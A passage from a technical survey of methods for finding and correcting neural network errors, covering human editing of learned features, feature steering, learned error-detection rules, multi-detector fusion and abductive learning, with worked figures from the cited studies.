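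Blocking features during training can therefore be very effective, at least for a while. These results are weaker evidence about human editors, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu used automatic tests to choose the features. They also had a misaligned copy of the model for comparison, so they knew what fault to look for.

### Faults that nobody mentioned

In practice, an editor may have no such warning. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on planted confounders, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Then they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only one of two groups about possible confounders.

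The answers ranged from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the medians.

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people more hesitant about the faulty model, but no method led them to reject it. Even with a warning, only people who saw scores for named concepts rejected it, and that method requires someone to put the confounder on the list of concepts. Heat maps also often highlighted the tag in sound models that did not rely on it, so an editor who trusted them might have removed something harmless.

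*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown confounders. It measures how much the explanations of faulty models differ from those of sound ones. But a person might not notice a measurable difference, especially with only one model to look at.

Poor explanations can also do harm. In a study of 1,150 people described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), those who saw uninformative explanations predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately than those who saw none. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether extra material in an explanation, such as accuracy statistics, could persuade people that a biased model was fair. As its title indicates, this material won the models unjustified support.

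None of these studies gave people a list of learned features to edit, and Adebayo and colleagues tested only images. The newsgroup result suggests that people do better when a confounder appears as words that are obviously out of place. Less encouragingly, FIND's workers kept features like "his surgical expertise" even after explicit instructions about gender. An obvious next experiment would be to give SHIFT's 67 features to people who know only that the classifier should recognise professions.

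### When a label describes only part of a feature

Even an editor who knows what to look for can misjudge a feature. People usually check a feature's label by strengthening or weakening the feature once. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this test is too narrow. They added a feature's direction to a model's activations at several positive and negative strengths, both alone and together with other features.

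One feature of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small chat model, had a label meaning roughly "says that it is an AI and compares itself with humans". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed this feature in the negative direction and had the model answer three open-ended questions. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as the label would suggest. But the edit also changed the model's voice, which the label doesn't mention. The share of answers written as a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, while the text stayed about as fluent as before.

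They found a similar switch in a Qwen model, where strengthening an "AI self-disclaimer" feature replaced disclaimers with philosophical musing. That case is less clear, because only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. A search of the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features found no other clear example, so it is not known how common such features are. However, earlier studies they cite had found that even high-confidence labels can be poor predictors of what a feature does to the output.

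Removing several features together can cause damage that doesn't occur when each is removed alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took three Qwen features connected with philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three at the same setting, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but were filled with meaningless codes. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they distorted the activations by a similar amount in random directions. Suppressing five other sets of three features produced no such codes in 360 answers, although it often damaged the text in other ways.

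SHIFT is less exposed to the first problem than a method that relies on labels alone, because Marks and colleagues also looked at how each feature affected the model's predictions. But they inspected the features one at a time and then removed 55 together. The removal may well be gentler than suppression of this kind, which changes the activations at every word, whether or not the feature is active. The classifier's accuracy on the biographies also shows no serious damage to that task. For a model with wider uses, an editor would need to test all the removals together, including on tasks that seem unrelated to the labels.

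## Learning rules that predict when a model is wrong

People who edited text classifiers had to judge each feature by reading it, and they easily missed faults that nobody had mentioned. Another approach starts from the model's mistakes. If a model has already answered many questions whose answers are known, a program can search for conditions under which the model is usually wrong and turn them into rules. The rules then check the model's new answers without changing the model.

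Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*. Their networks use a sequence of timed GPS positions to classify how a person is travelling: walking, cycling, bus, driving or train. They wanted to use the networks in places with other kinds of transport, such as rented scooters or the boats in Venice, where some classifications were bound to be wrong.

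### Error rules and their arithmetic

The method learns two rules for each class. The first detects errors:

error(*x*) ← the model predicts class *i* for *x*, and at least one of the error conditions for class *i* holds

Xi and colleagues used two kinds of condition. Some came from extra networks that each recognise a single class, and another was met when the speed exceeded a limit taken from the training trips. A rule for "walking" could therefore flag a trip if the cycling network detects cycling or if the person moves too fast.

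Two numbers describe how well the model handles a class. Its precision *P* is the share of its "walking" labels that are right, and its recall *R* is the share of real walking trips that it labels "walking". Suppose a rule flags a share *s* of the "walking" labels and is right about a share *c* of those. Withdrawing the flagged labels leaves a precision of

*P*′ = (*P* − *s*(1 − *c*)) / (1 − *s*)

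because *s*(1 − *c*) of the labels were correct and the rule removed them anyway. The change in precision is

*P*′ − *P* = *s* · (*c* − (1 − *P*)) / (1 − *s*)

This is positive only if *c* is greater than 1 − *P*, the model's error rate for the class, so the rule has to do better than flagging labels at random. Recall falls by the fraction *s*(1 − *c*)/*P*.

If a model assigns 1,000 "walking" labels and 800 are right, its precision is *P* = 0.8. A rule flags 100 of these labels (*s* = 0.1), and 60 of those are wrong (*c* = 0.6). Removing the flagged labels leaves 900, of which 760 are right, so precision rises to 0.844. It also removes 40 of the 800 correct labels, so recall falls by 5%, for example from 0.80 to 0.76. If only 20 of the 100 flagged labels were wrong, precision would stay at 0.8 and recall would fall by 10%.

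The user sets ε, the largest acceptable drop in recall. The learner starts with no conditions and repeatedly adds the one that catches the most errors, as long as the total number of correct labels flagged does not exceed ε times the number of trips that truly belong to the class. On test data similar to the training data, recall never fell by more than ε.

The second rule assigns a new label. For example, it might change "walking" to "cycling" if the cycling network responds. The learner keeps such a rule only if it is right more often than the model's own labels for the new class.

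### Finding an error without fixing it

Xi and colleagues tested the rules on three networks, using GPS recordings from the GeoLife project. The rules detected between 78% and 98% of the networks' errors, and at least 98.7% of the predictions they flagged were in fact wrong. But detection and correction together barely changed accuracy, which rose from 74.7% to 76.0% for one network and from 75.1% to 76.3% for another, and stayed at 75.5% for the third.

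The rules detected the third network's errors best. If both results describe the same test trips, withholding the flagged answers would leave this network about 99% accurate on the rest. However, the correction rules produced no net gain in right answers. This gap between detecting and correcting errors is surprisingly wide. Later studies with images found errors much harder to detect.

In another test, the training data excluded walking and driving. The rules could not assign labels that were missing from the training data, so they could only flag these trips. Accuracy still improved by 6.4% to 8.5%, presumably because "unknown" counted as the right answer for these trips. When the rule learner also received 20% of the examples from the missing classes, all three networks reached about 65% accuracy, an improvement of 17–18%. This required no access to the networks' weights.

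### Labels that contradict each other

A model's own answers can also provide error conditions. *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that give each image a coarse label, such as "tank", and a fine one, such as "T-14". If a network labels a vehicle both "tank" and "2S19-MSTA", which is a self-propelled gun, at least one label must be wrong. The learner works out the incompatible pairs from labelled examples, without being given a list of which vehicles are tanks. It also uses the answers of other networks as conditions.

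Kricheli and colleagues changed what the learner tries to achieve. Xi and colleagues had maximised the precision of the model's remaining labels, while the new learner maximises the F1 score for detecting errors:

F1 = 2 · (errors flagged) / (all labels flagged + all errors)

The table gives this score as a percentage for three sets of images. The neural detector is a separate network trained to predict errors directly from the image.

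| Images | Neural detector | Earlier rule learner | New rule learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 80.2 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| 50 ImageNet classes | 69.0 | 72.8 | 77.8 |
| 36 Open Images classes | 63.7 | 46.5 | 65.8 |

The comparison with the neural detector favours the rules somewhat, because they draw on the answers of several extra networks.

Contradictory labels alone expose few errors. On the military vehicles, the network got the fine label wrong in about 740 of 1,621 test images, but only 126 images had contradictory labels. When a network mistakes a T-72 for a T-90, its labels don't contradict each other, since both vehicles are tanks. The other networks' outputs must therefore have revealed most of the errors.

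Kricheli and colleagues also used the learned rules to repair errors, by training a network with a penalty for breaking them. Accuracy on the fine labels of military vehicles rose from 54.4% to 62.4%, with gains of 0.5 and 2.4 points on the other two sets. About 131 more vehicles got the right fine label, but the number of contradictory images fell by only 39, so the penalty, or some other difference in training, must have improved accuracy in ways other than removing contradictions.

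### Sending doubtful answers to a larger model

Flagging an error is more useful when a better answer is available from another source. In *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, Yang, Cornelio and colleagues (2025) used error rules to decide when a small language model needed help from a larger one. The small model, Phi-3 Mini, turned word problems into equations, and a mathematical solver computed the answers.

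Some of the error conditions measured how complicated the equations were, for instance by counting equations and operators. Others measured disagreement among Phi-3's ten answers to each problem. People chose these kinds of condition, and the learner used about 100 labelled problems to find the ranges that best indicated an error. When a rule flagged an answer, a larger model received the problem, the first set of equations, the condition that triggered the rule, and advice such as using fewer equations.

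The table gives accuracy in per cent on algebra problems (DRAW-1K) and school mathematics problems (GSM-8K).

| Method | Algebra | School mathematics | Problems sent to the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, one answer | 75.2 | 52.2 | None |
| Phi-3, most common solvable answer of ten | 81.9 | 61.7 | None |
| Phi-3 corrects its own flagged answers | 78.8 | 66.2 | None |
| GPT-4o corrects flagged answers | 85.7 | 74.4 | 36% and 43% |
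| DeepSeek corrects flagged answers | 87.8 | 75.0 | 36% and 43% |
| DeepSeek answers everything | 92.4 | 86.2 | All |

The larger model is more accurate on its own, so the benefit of the rules is lower cost. The rules are much better than chance at finding the problems the smaller model gets wrong. Sending a random 36% of the algebra problems to DeepSeek would give an accuracy of about 0.64 × 75.2 + 0.36 × 92.4 = 81.4%, compared with 87.8% using the rules. The same calculation for school mathematics gives 66.8%, compared with 75.0% using the rules.

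The rules are less useful without a stronger model to correct the answers they flag. When Phi-3 corrected its own flagged algebra answers, it did no better than taking its most common answer, and worse than taking the most common answer that the solver could solve.

### Choosing among six detectors

In unfamiliar conditions, the available models may all be unreliable in different ways, with no stronger model to use instead. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) combined six networks that detect objects in simulated aerial photographs of a city. They trained five of the networks in one kind of weather each (rain, snow, fog, dust or falling maple leaves) and the sixth in clear conditions. The 15 test sets mixed these conditions in new ways.

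Each detector has its own error rules, and one further rule forbids giving an object two different classes. A program then decides which detectors to trust for which classes. Suppose the fog detector labels an object "vehicle" and the snow detector labels it "construction". Accepting both creates a conflict. The program can reject all the snow detector's "construction" labels, which removes the conflict but may leave other objects without a label. It looks for the choice that

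- labels as many objects as possible, and
- keeps the rate of conflicts below a limit δ.

If an object still has several labels, the program keeps the one with the highest confidence. This is a form of abduction, because the program uses the conflicts between detectors to infer which ones to trust. The systems in the next section instead work back from a known answer.

On average, the exact version of the method improved F1 by 13.6% and accuracy by 16.6% over the best single detector. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.57 on one test set but only from 0.57 to 0.58 on another. On the hardest set, it rose from 0.18 to 0.21, so most of the errors remained.

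The method also did far better than a majority vote, but the vote in this study was strangely poor, with a lower F1 than the average single detector on every test set. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer detectors, tested several kinds of vote. A plain vote among the detectors that had found the object reached an average F1 of 0.636, compared with 0.632 for the exact version of the logical method and 0.55 for the best single detector. A vote that counted a missed object as a vote for "nothing there" scored only 0.46, so the earlier result may depend on how the votes were counted. Combining detectors clearly helps, but under ordinary conditions the logical method does no better than a sensible vote.

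The logical method helps when several detectors make the same mistake. In a simulated attack, three of the six detectors gave the same wrong label to each affected object. When the attack affected 90% of the objects, F1 was 0.42 for the logical method and 0.35 for the vote.

The follow-up also replaced hand-written error conditions, such as "this pedestrian is not on a street", with learned ones. For each detector and class, the program groups the internal encodings of the training detections around three typical points. A second model then estimates the chance of an error from a new detection's distances to these points. In the mixed weather of the test sets, the learned conditions caught only about 19% of the errors, though 74% of the detections they flagged were errors. They probably missed so many partly because the model had learned from mistakes in familiar weather, and mistakes caused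 by a new mixture may not resemble those.

The hand-written and learned conditions led to almost the same final F1, although they flagged very different detections. On one test set, both flagged the same 405 detections, while the learned conditions alone flagged another 3,347 and the hand-written ones alone another 4,921. Combining the two sets of conditions made the results slightly worse because it also discarded more correct labels. Since such different flags led to almost the same F1, the score probably depends little on them and mostly on the agreement between detectors. Running the method without any error rules would test this.

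Agreement between detectors is also a limited guide. The method can only choose among labels that some detector has proposed, so it can't correct an object that all six mislabel. It also needs the detectors to disagree. In the 2026 study, a detector for colour photographs and another for infrared images hardly ever disagreed about an object's class, and combining them gave an F1 of 0.672, slightly below the infrared detector's 0.680.

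The results may also overstate performance in real use. Both studies used the true positions of objects to work out which detections referred to the same thing, and the 2026 study removed detections that matched no real object. A system in an unfamiliar place would not have this information.

### Describing the images a model gets wrong

Rules about past mistakes can also show what to add to the training data. In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera looked for groups of similar images on which a network often fails. They created such groups by making one kind of object rare in the training data. In their main example, the training data contained few utility bikes, which look like mountain bikes, so the network labelled them "sports bicycle" instead of "urban bicycle".

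After training the network, they tested it on separate images and sorted these into failures and successes. They described each image as a list of facts, such as each object's shape, colour, material and direction. A rule learner then searched for descriptions that fit the failures but not the successes. One resulting rule classed a scene as hard if it contained a yellow rubber utility bike facing south.

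Collevati and colleagues then generated new images that matched the rules or, for real photographs, selected matching ones from the large ImageNet collection. They retrained the network with these images added to its training data, and report that this reduced errors considerably.

However, the rules can be too specific. The network failed on utility bikes because it had seen so few of them, and the colour and direction in the rule may only reflect which bikes happened to be in the test images. In one example, the learner produced four rules that combined size, colour, material and direction differently, but all four involved utility bikes. A person could notice this and ask for images of all kinds of utility bikes, while a program that followed the rules exactly would add a narrower set.

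The rules are also limited to describing failures in terms of the listed facts. If shadows made the network fail but were not among the facts, the learner could at best find something that tends to occur with shadows. The facts about the computer-generated scenes came from the image generator and were always correct, but another program had to extract the facts from photographs, and that program can make mistakes.

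### Rules written by a language model

In *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write each rule as a short Python program, so the conditions don't have to come from a fixed list. Their system, NeSyS, corrects small language models that predict what will happen after an action. They tested it in three text environments: simple science experiments (ScienceWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and crafting in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft). In each test, the model had to choose the correct next state from several candidates.

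NeSyS first runs the small model on a development set, separate from the training and test data, and groups similar errors. For each group, GPT-5-mini writes a rule, which is a program that gives every candidate a score, normally from −1 to 1, or 0 if the rule does not apply. NeSyS keeps a rule only if it raises accuracy on the development set. If the rule does not, GPT-5-mini receives the cases that it made worse and has up to three attempts to improve it.

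The scores then change the probability *p* that the small model gives to each candidate:

*p*′ = *p* · exp(γ*E*)

Here *E* is the weighted sum of the candidate's rule scores, and γ is one more than the largest difference between the candidates' log probabilities. A candidate whose *E* is at least one point higher than another's therefore always gets a higher adjusted score, no matter how much more probability the model assigns to the other. With γ fixed at 1, average accuracy for the smaller of the two models fell from 82.7% to 70.1%.

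Next, NeSyS trains the small model further, mainly on examples that the rules do not cover. Some of the old rules may now lower accuracy, so NeSyS removes those that do and has new ones written for the remaining errors. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the final system's network with the rules switched off.

| Environment and network | Before training | Trained on all examples | NeSyS | NeSyS network without rules |
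|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, Llama 1B | 32.3 | 64.4 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen 4B | 46.9 | 68.3 | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| WebShop, Llama 1B | 22.2 | 47.5 | 92.2 | 45.9 |
| WebShop, Qwen 4B | 28.9 | 47.3 | 92.6 | 46.1 |
| PlanCraft, Llama 1B | 66.4 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 75.4 |
| PlanCraft, Qwen 4B | 67.9 | 90.1 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

NeSyS did better than ordinary training in five of the six cases, using 35–60% of the training examples. The Llama model's starting scores were low partly because Zhao and colleagues used that model's own wrong answers as the incorrect choices. The rules may also distinguish text written by Llama from text from the environment. In a smaller test without ready-made choices, the predictions and rules together raised a shopping agent's average reward from 0.276 to 0.328, while the predictions alone brought no improvement.

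Some of the gain could come from GPT-5-mini's knowledge. When Qwen 4B wrote the rules for itself, accuracy on PlanCraft was 87.1%, compared with 87.4% with GPT-5-mini's rules in the same setting. On WebShop, only six of Qwen's rules passed the check, compared with 30 of GPT-5-mini's, and accuracy was 80.3% instead of 92.6%.

Checking a rule on the development set is a weaker test than it may seem, because the errors that prompted the rule come from the same set. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a second set to choose rules. The results on new test questions show that many of the rules carry over within an environment. But a rule can pass the check even if it is often wrong, as long as it helps overall. When a rule gave any candidate a score on PlanCraft's development set, it favoured the right answer in 22–26% of cases and a wrong one in about 14%. In the rest, it favoured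 neither the right answer nor the best wrong one.

The rules also leave many errors in the network itself. On WebShop questions about what a search will return, both networks got 0% right even after further training, while NeSyS got 100% right with its rules. Training mainly on examples that the rules do not cover saves time, but gives the network fewer training examples of the cases where it depends on the rules.

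## Working back from a known answer to correct what the network read

Error rules can flag a doubtful label, but correcting it takes other information, such as a known answer. If the digit-addition system reads a 3 and a 6, but the total is known to be 8, at least one reading is wrong and only nine pairs of digits could be right. A program can pick the pair that best fits the images and train the network to read them that way. This is abduction, which Leiva and colleagues used to decide which of several detectors to trust. Here it produces new training labels to try to repair a single network.

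Dai, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning*, compare the method to how Charles Bowditch deciphered a Mayan calendar inscription. Bowditch could already read some of the numbers. For the others, he tried numbers that looked similar and kept those that made the dates agree with the rules of the calendar.

### Reading symbols without labels

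Dai and colleagues tested their method, abductive learning, on images of equations built from four symbols: 0, 1, + and =. Each equation was labelled correct or incorrect, but the individual symbols had no labels. The background rules specified that equations have the form X + Y = Z and are calculated digit by digit from right to left. The rules did not include the results of 0 + 0, 0 + 1 or 1 + 1, so the system had to learn what "+" meant as well as what the symbols looked like.

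An untrained network may read five images as 1 1 1 1 1, which cannot be an equation because it has no operator. The system then corrects the reading in three steps:

1. It blanks the symbols it estimates to be wrong, leaving 1 _ 1 _ 1.
2. A logic program fills the blanks with symbols that make a valid equation, 1 + 1 = 1, and adds the rule that 1 + 1 gives 1.
3. The network trains on the new reading, which helps it tell + and = from the other symbols.

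The retrained network reads the images again, and the cycle repeats.

Dai and colleagues limit how many symbols the program may revise at once. Otherwise, it could replace every symbol to form any valid equation, whatever the images showed. A single equation is also weak evidence, because the images might really show 0 + 1 = 1. The program therefore takes a sample of the training data and looks for revisions and rules that make as many equations in it as possible consistent.

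Abductive learning was more accurate than three types of neural network, including a transformer, and it learned the correct rules for the unknown operation. The three networks' accuracy fell quickly towards chance as the equations got longer. Abductive learning was about as accurate when trained on 1,200 equations of five to eight symbols as when trained on all 6,600, which had up to 26 symbols. Its own network also became better at reading single symbols, although it never received a correct label for one. Forty volunteers did worse than the system on an easier version of the task. They had no trouble telling the symbols apart, but made mistakes when checking whether a set of rules was consistent.

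In another test, the images showed chessboards with handwritten digits in place of the pieces, and each board was labeled only as valid or invalid. Abductive learning reached about 98% accuracy, compared with 74% for an ordinary image network.

### Searching backwards through a calculation

Dai and colleagues find the symbols to revise largely by trial and error. *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the structure of the calculation to guide the search. Its network reads handwritten formulas made of single digits and the four basic operators, and the training data give only the result of each formula. A grammar ensures the network's reading is a valid formula, and a calculator then works out its value.

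Suppose the network reads 3 + 6 × 2, which is 15, but the known result is 13. The method, called back-search, starts from the result and works out what each part would have to be:

- For the sum to be 13, the 3 would have to be a 1, or 6 × 2 would have to be 10.
- For 6 × 2 to be 10, the 6 would have to be a 5. Changing the 2 does not work, because 10 ÷ 6 is not a digit.
- Changing either operator does not give 13.

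This leaves two possible corrections, 1 + 6 × 2 and 3 + 5 × 2. Back-search ranks replacements by the ratio

*p*(new symbol) / *p*(old symbol)

where *p* is the probability from the network. If the network gave the 3 a probability of 0.95 and 1 only 0.01, but was torn between 6 (0.6) and 5 (0.3), the ratios would be about 0.01 and 0.5. The search would choose 3 + 5 × 2, and the network would train on that reading. The basic version can change only one symbol. A longer version repeats the search and mixes in random changes, so it can also reach corrections that need several.

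Li and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out readings and learns only from those that happen to give the right result. Hardly any do early in training. The table shows the percentage of new formulas for which each method's reading gave the right result.

| Training method | With 25% of the training data | With all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a memory of past successes | 5.1 | 71.7 |
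| The same, after pretraining on some labelled symbols | 68.7 | 95.6 |
| Back-search | 93.3 | 98.5 |

Much of the gap closes when reinforcement learning gets a few labelled symbols to start with, but back-search needs none and is still ahead.

Li and colleagues also checked the individual symbols, and 99.7% were correct. The test formulas contain 5.6 symbols on average. If errors were independent, about 98.3% of the formulas would have no misread symbols, which is very close to the 98.5% that had the right result. Few of the right results can therefore have come from wrong readings. The test images were not in the training set, so the repair carried over to new handwriting.

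Li and colleagues also used back-search to train a network that turns questions about pictures into small programs. With a quarter of the training data, it answered 87.3% of questions correctly, compared with 67.8% for reinforcement learning. Searching for several steps helped little on this task. They suggest this is because many different programs can lead to an answer such as "yes", so the answer gives little information about which program is correct.

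### When the most probable correction is wrong

The digit-addition system shows how a correction of this kind can go wrong. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, and the known total is 8. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being 3 and 0.1 of being 2. It gives the second a probability of 0.6 of being 6 and 0.35 of being 5. Its reading is 3 + 6 = 9, which contradicts the total. Only two pairs that add up to 8 have any probability:

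P(3, 5) = 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315

P(2, 6) = 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

The program chooses 3 + 5, which is right.

Now take another 3 and 5 in less clear handwriting. The network gives the first image 0.5 for 3 and 0.45 for 2, and the second 0.7 for 6 and 0.25 for 5. Its reading is again 3 + 6, but the probabilities have changed:

P(3, 5) = 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125

P(2, 6) = 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315

The program now chooses 2 + 6. The network had read the 3 correctly but misread the 5 as a 6, and the correction changes the 3 to a 2 and keeps the 6. Both training labels are wrong, even though the total of 8 is right. Preferring the smallest change would not help, because 2 + 6 and 3 + 5 each change exactly one digit of the network's reading.

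Li and colleagues call such cases spurious corrections and leave them as an open problem. According to *Ambiguity-Aware Abductive Learning* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a network that trains on a wrong label becomes more confident in its mistake, which makes the same wrong correction more likely next time. The risk is greatest at the start of training, when the network's probabilities are least reliable, so earlier versions of abductive learning often needed some labelled examples or a pretrained network.

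He and colleagues train on all the possible corrections at once, each weighted by its share of the total probability. In the example, 2 + 6 gets a weight of 0.315 / (0.315 + 0.125) = 0.72, and 3 + 5 gets 0.28. The network then trains on the first image as 72% a 2 and 28% a 3, and on the second as 72% a 6 and 28% a 5.

A label of 0.28 still pushes the network the wrong way, because the network had given the first image a 0.5 chance of being a 3. But it pushes less strongly than a label that rules out 3 altogether, which leaves more room for other examples to correct the error. If the network starts to read 3s as 2s, it will also read two 3s as a total of 4 when the known total is 6. Such contradictions can undo a spurious correction, unless the wrong reading happens to fit every training example, a problem the next section covers.

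He and colleagues prove that their procedure increases the probability that the network gives to the known answers. Like the original digit-addition system, it adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that fit a total. They report better results than earlier versions of abductive learning on digit addition and handwritten formulas. The drawback is that the program has to list every candidate. Two single digits can add up to 9 in ten ways, but two four-digit numbers can add up to 9,999 in 10,000 ways.

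### Learning which outputs to reconsider

The search becomes much harder when an answer has many parts. A Sudoku board has 81 cells, so there are 2⁸¹ possible sets of cells to blank. The original form of abductive learning tries such sets and uses a solver to check each time whether the remaining cells allow a solution. Hu, Dai and colleagues estimate in *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (2024) that this may take more than a billion solver calls for a single board.

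The alternative, abductive reflection, calls the solver once. The network fills in the whole Sudoku board and, at the same time, labels each of the 81 cells 0 or 1, where 1 marks a likely error. The system blanks the marked cells, and the solver fills them in according to the rules.

The network learns to flag errors from the rules, without labels that say which cells are wrong. A board gets one point for every row, column and 3 × 3 box without a repeated number, and ten more if the whole board is consistent. The reward for a set of flags is the number of points gained by removing the flagged cells. Flagging everything would remove all the repeats, so Hu and colleagues add a penalty:

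max(0, *C* − share of cells kept)²

With *C* = 0.8, the penalty is zero as long as the network keeps at least 80% of its own answers. The network also trains on solved boards in the usual way.

The system solved 97.4% of 1,000 test puzzles given as numbers. The same kind of network without flags or a solver solved 55.6%, and the best of three other methods solved 76.5%. With solutions for only 2,000 of its 20,000 training puzzles, the system still solved 94.7%.

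A solver alone gets all of these puzzles right, though, so they hardly need a neural network. The network is supposed to save time by leaving the solver fewer cells to fill. The time fell from 105.8 to 31.9 seconds with a slow solver, but only from 0.227 to 0.217 seconds with a fast one, a small gain for a system that gets 2.6% of the puzzles wrong. Setting *C* to 0.7 raised accuracy to 99.1% but made the system slightly slower than the fast solver alone.

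The case for abductive reflection is much stronger when the puzzles are images of handwritten digits, because a solver cannot correct a misread digit. Hu and colleagues tested an image network that reads 99.6% of digits correctly. Each board consists of 81 images, with 0 for an empty cell, so only about 72% of boards (0.996⁸¹) should be free of misreadings. The image network and solver together solved 67.8% of boards. Abductive reflection solved 77.8%, or 93.5% when its image network had first trained on unlabelled images.

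The next table compares ways of choosing the cells to blank on these image puzzles, using the same network and solver.

| How the system chooses cells | Network errors caught (%) | Boards solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 20% of cells with the lowest confidence | 82.6 | 64.3 |
| A separate error detector trained on artificial data | 95.9 | 82.7 |
| Abductive reflection | 99.0 | 93.5 |

Small differences in detection matter a lot because a single missed error can spoil a board. The network's confidence was a poor way to detect errors, partly because it reflects accidental patterns in the training data. In one puzzle, the network got a cell in the third row wrong, and its confidence also dropped for a correct cell in the first row. The two cells were also in different columns, but a particular pair of numbers had often appeared in them together in training.

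In the terms used here, abductive reflection is mainly an override. The network has learned to flag the cells where it is likely to be wrong, and the solver replaces them every time, but the network will probably make similar mistakes on the next board.

### Rules about moving objects

Unlike the rules of Sudoku, rules about the physical world usually have exceptions. *Neurosymbolic Learning on Activity Summarization of Video Data* (Kommrusch, Bhave and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from the company Leela AI that corrects networks which detect objects and body positions in video. The system relies on constraints, such as that objects do not vanish without a cause and that limbs can change their motion only so fast, because no one supplies the right answer for a frame.

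The system uses a wrist's previous speed and acceleration to predict where it should be. At 30 frames per second, the chosen limit allows the wrist to be about 7 centimetres from that point, plus a margin of about 10 centimetres. If the network places the wrist further away, the system uses the predicted point instead and may save the frame as a new training example. It found 87 such frames out of 7,135.

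The limit suits ordinary activities such as hammering. But Kommrusch and colleagues note that a baseball pitch can involve changes in acceleration five times as fast. By their formula, the wrist could then be 37 centimetres from the predicted point. In a video of a pitcher, the system could reject a correct position and train the network on a false one. To reduce such risks, they save a corrected body position only if the error lasts one or two frames and the network then recovers.

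They were similarly careful with objects. When a ladder in use disappeared from the network's output, they saved the last frame in which the network had detected it, because something might be hiding the ladder in the next frame. Their early results show little benefit. Retraining seemed to improve the recognition of some objects, but they had too few examples to measure by how much, and it did not appear to improve the body positions.

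### When the rules are at fault

A wrong rule can do more harm than an uncertain reading. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5 and the known answer is 8, but someone has written a rule that multiplies the digits instead of adding them. Even if the network reads both digits correctly, the rule gives 15, which contradicts the answer. The only pairs of digits with a product of 8 are 1 and 8, and 2 and 4, so every available correction replaces two right readings with two wrong ones, and more training makes the network worse.

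Yang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Abductive Learning in the Presence of Inaccurate Rules*, found that inaccurate rules can make such a system less accurate than an ordinary network trained without any rules. In their tests, the system receives a mixture of right and wrong rules and has to work out which to use. Each doubtful rule *i* has a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5. A possible reading then gets a score based on the rules it satisfies:

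score = 1 − Π*ᵢ* (1 − *wᵢ*), over the doubtful rules that agree with the reading and the answer

For example, the answer might be 4 and the two rules addition and multiplication, each with a weight of 0.5. Reading the digits as 2 and 2 satisfies both rules and scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Reading them as 1 and 3 satisfies only addition, and reading them as 1 and 4 satisfies only multiplication, so each scores 0.5. Training adjusts the rule weights and the network together so that high-scoring readings also have high probabilities. If the network gives a fairly high probability to an image pair showing a 1 and a 3, the weight of the addition rule rises. After training, the system treats rules with a weight of at least 0.5 as accurate.

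Yang, Shao and colleagues report that the method tolerates at least twice as many inaccurate rules as accurate ones. However, the network has to be reasonably good from the start, because the system evaluates the rules using the network's readings. All the systems in their comparison began with a pretrained network. The method also only selects from the rules it receives, so changing the weights cannot supply a missing rule.

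### Adding a missing condition to a rule

Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues (2026), in *Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention*, address incomplete rules with a system called NeTheR. It starts from an expert's rule and edits it to fit labelled examples. They illustrate the problem with a collection of photographs. The task is to find pictures of birds or fish taken by Alice or Bob, leaving out Alice's pictures of animals that can fly. The expert's rule is

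(Alice or Bob) and (hollow bones or gills)

This misses penguins, which do not have hollow bones, and wrongly includes Alice's flying birds. The listed attributes don't include whether an animal is a bird, so rearranging the existing conditions cannot fully correct the rule.

NeTheR can edit a rule by removing a condition, adding one based on a listed attribute, or inserting a neural concept, a small network that takes the image as input and returns a probability. It uses interventions to find which examples an edit could affect. It sets one part of the rule to "true" and records which rejected examples the rule now accepts, then sets that part to "false" and records which accepted examples the rule now rejects. NeTheR trains each new neural concept on the examples affected at that concept's position in the rule, using only their final labels.

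Training a network for every possible position would take too long, so NeTheR estimates the gain beforehand. It calculates the best score *B* and the worst score *W* that any network could achieve at a position, and expects

α*B* + (1 − α)*W*

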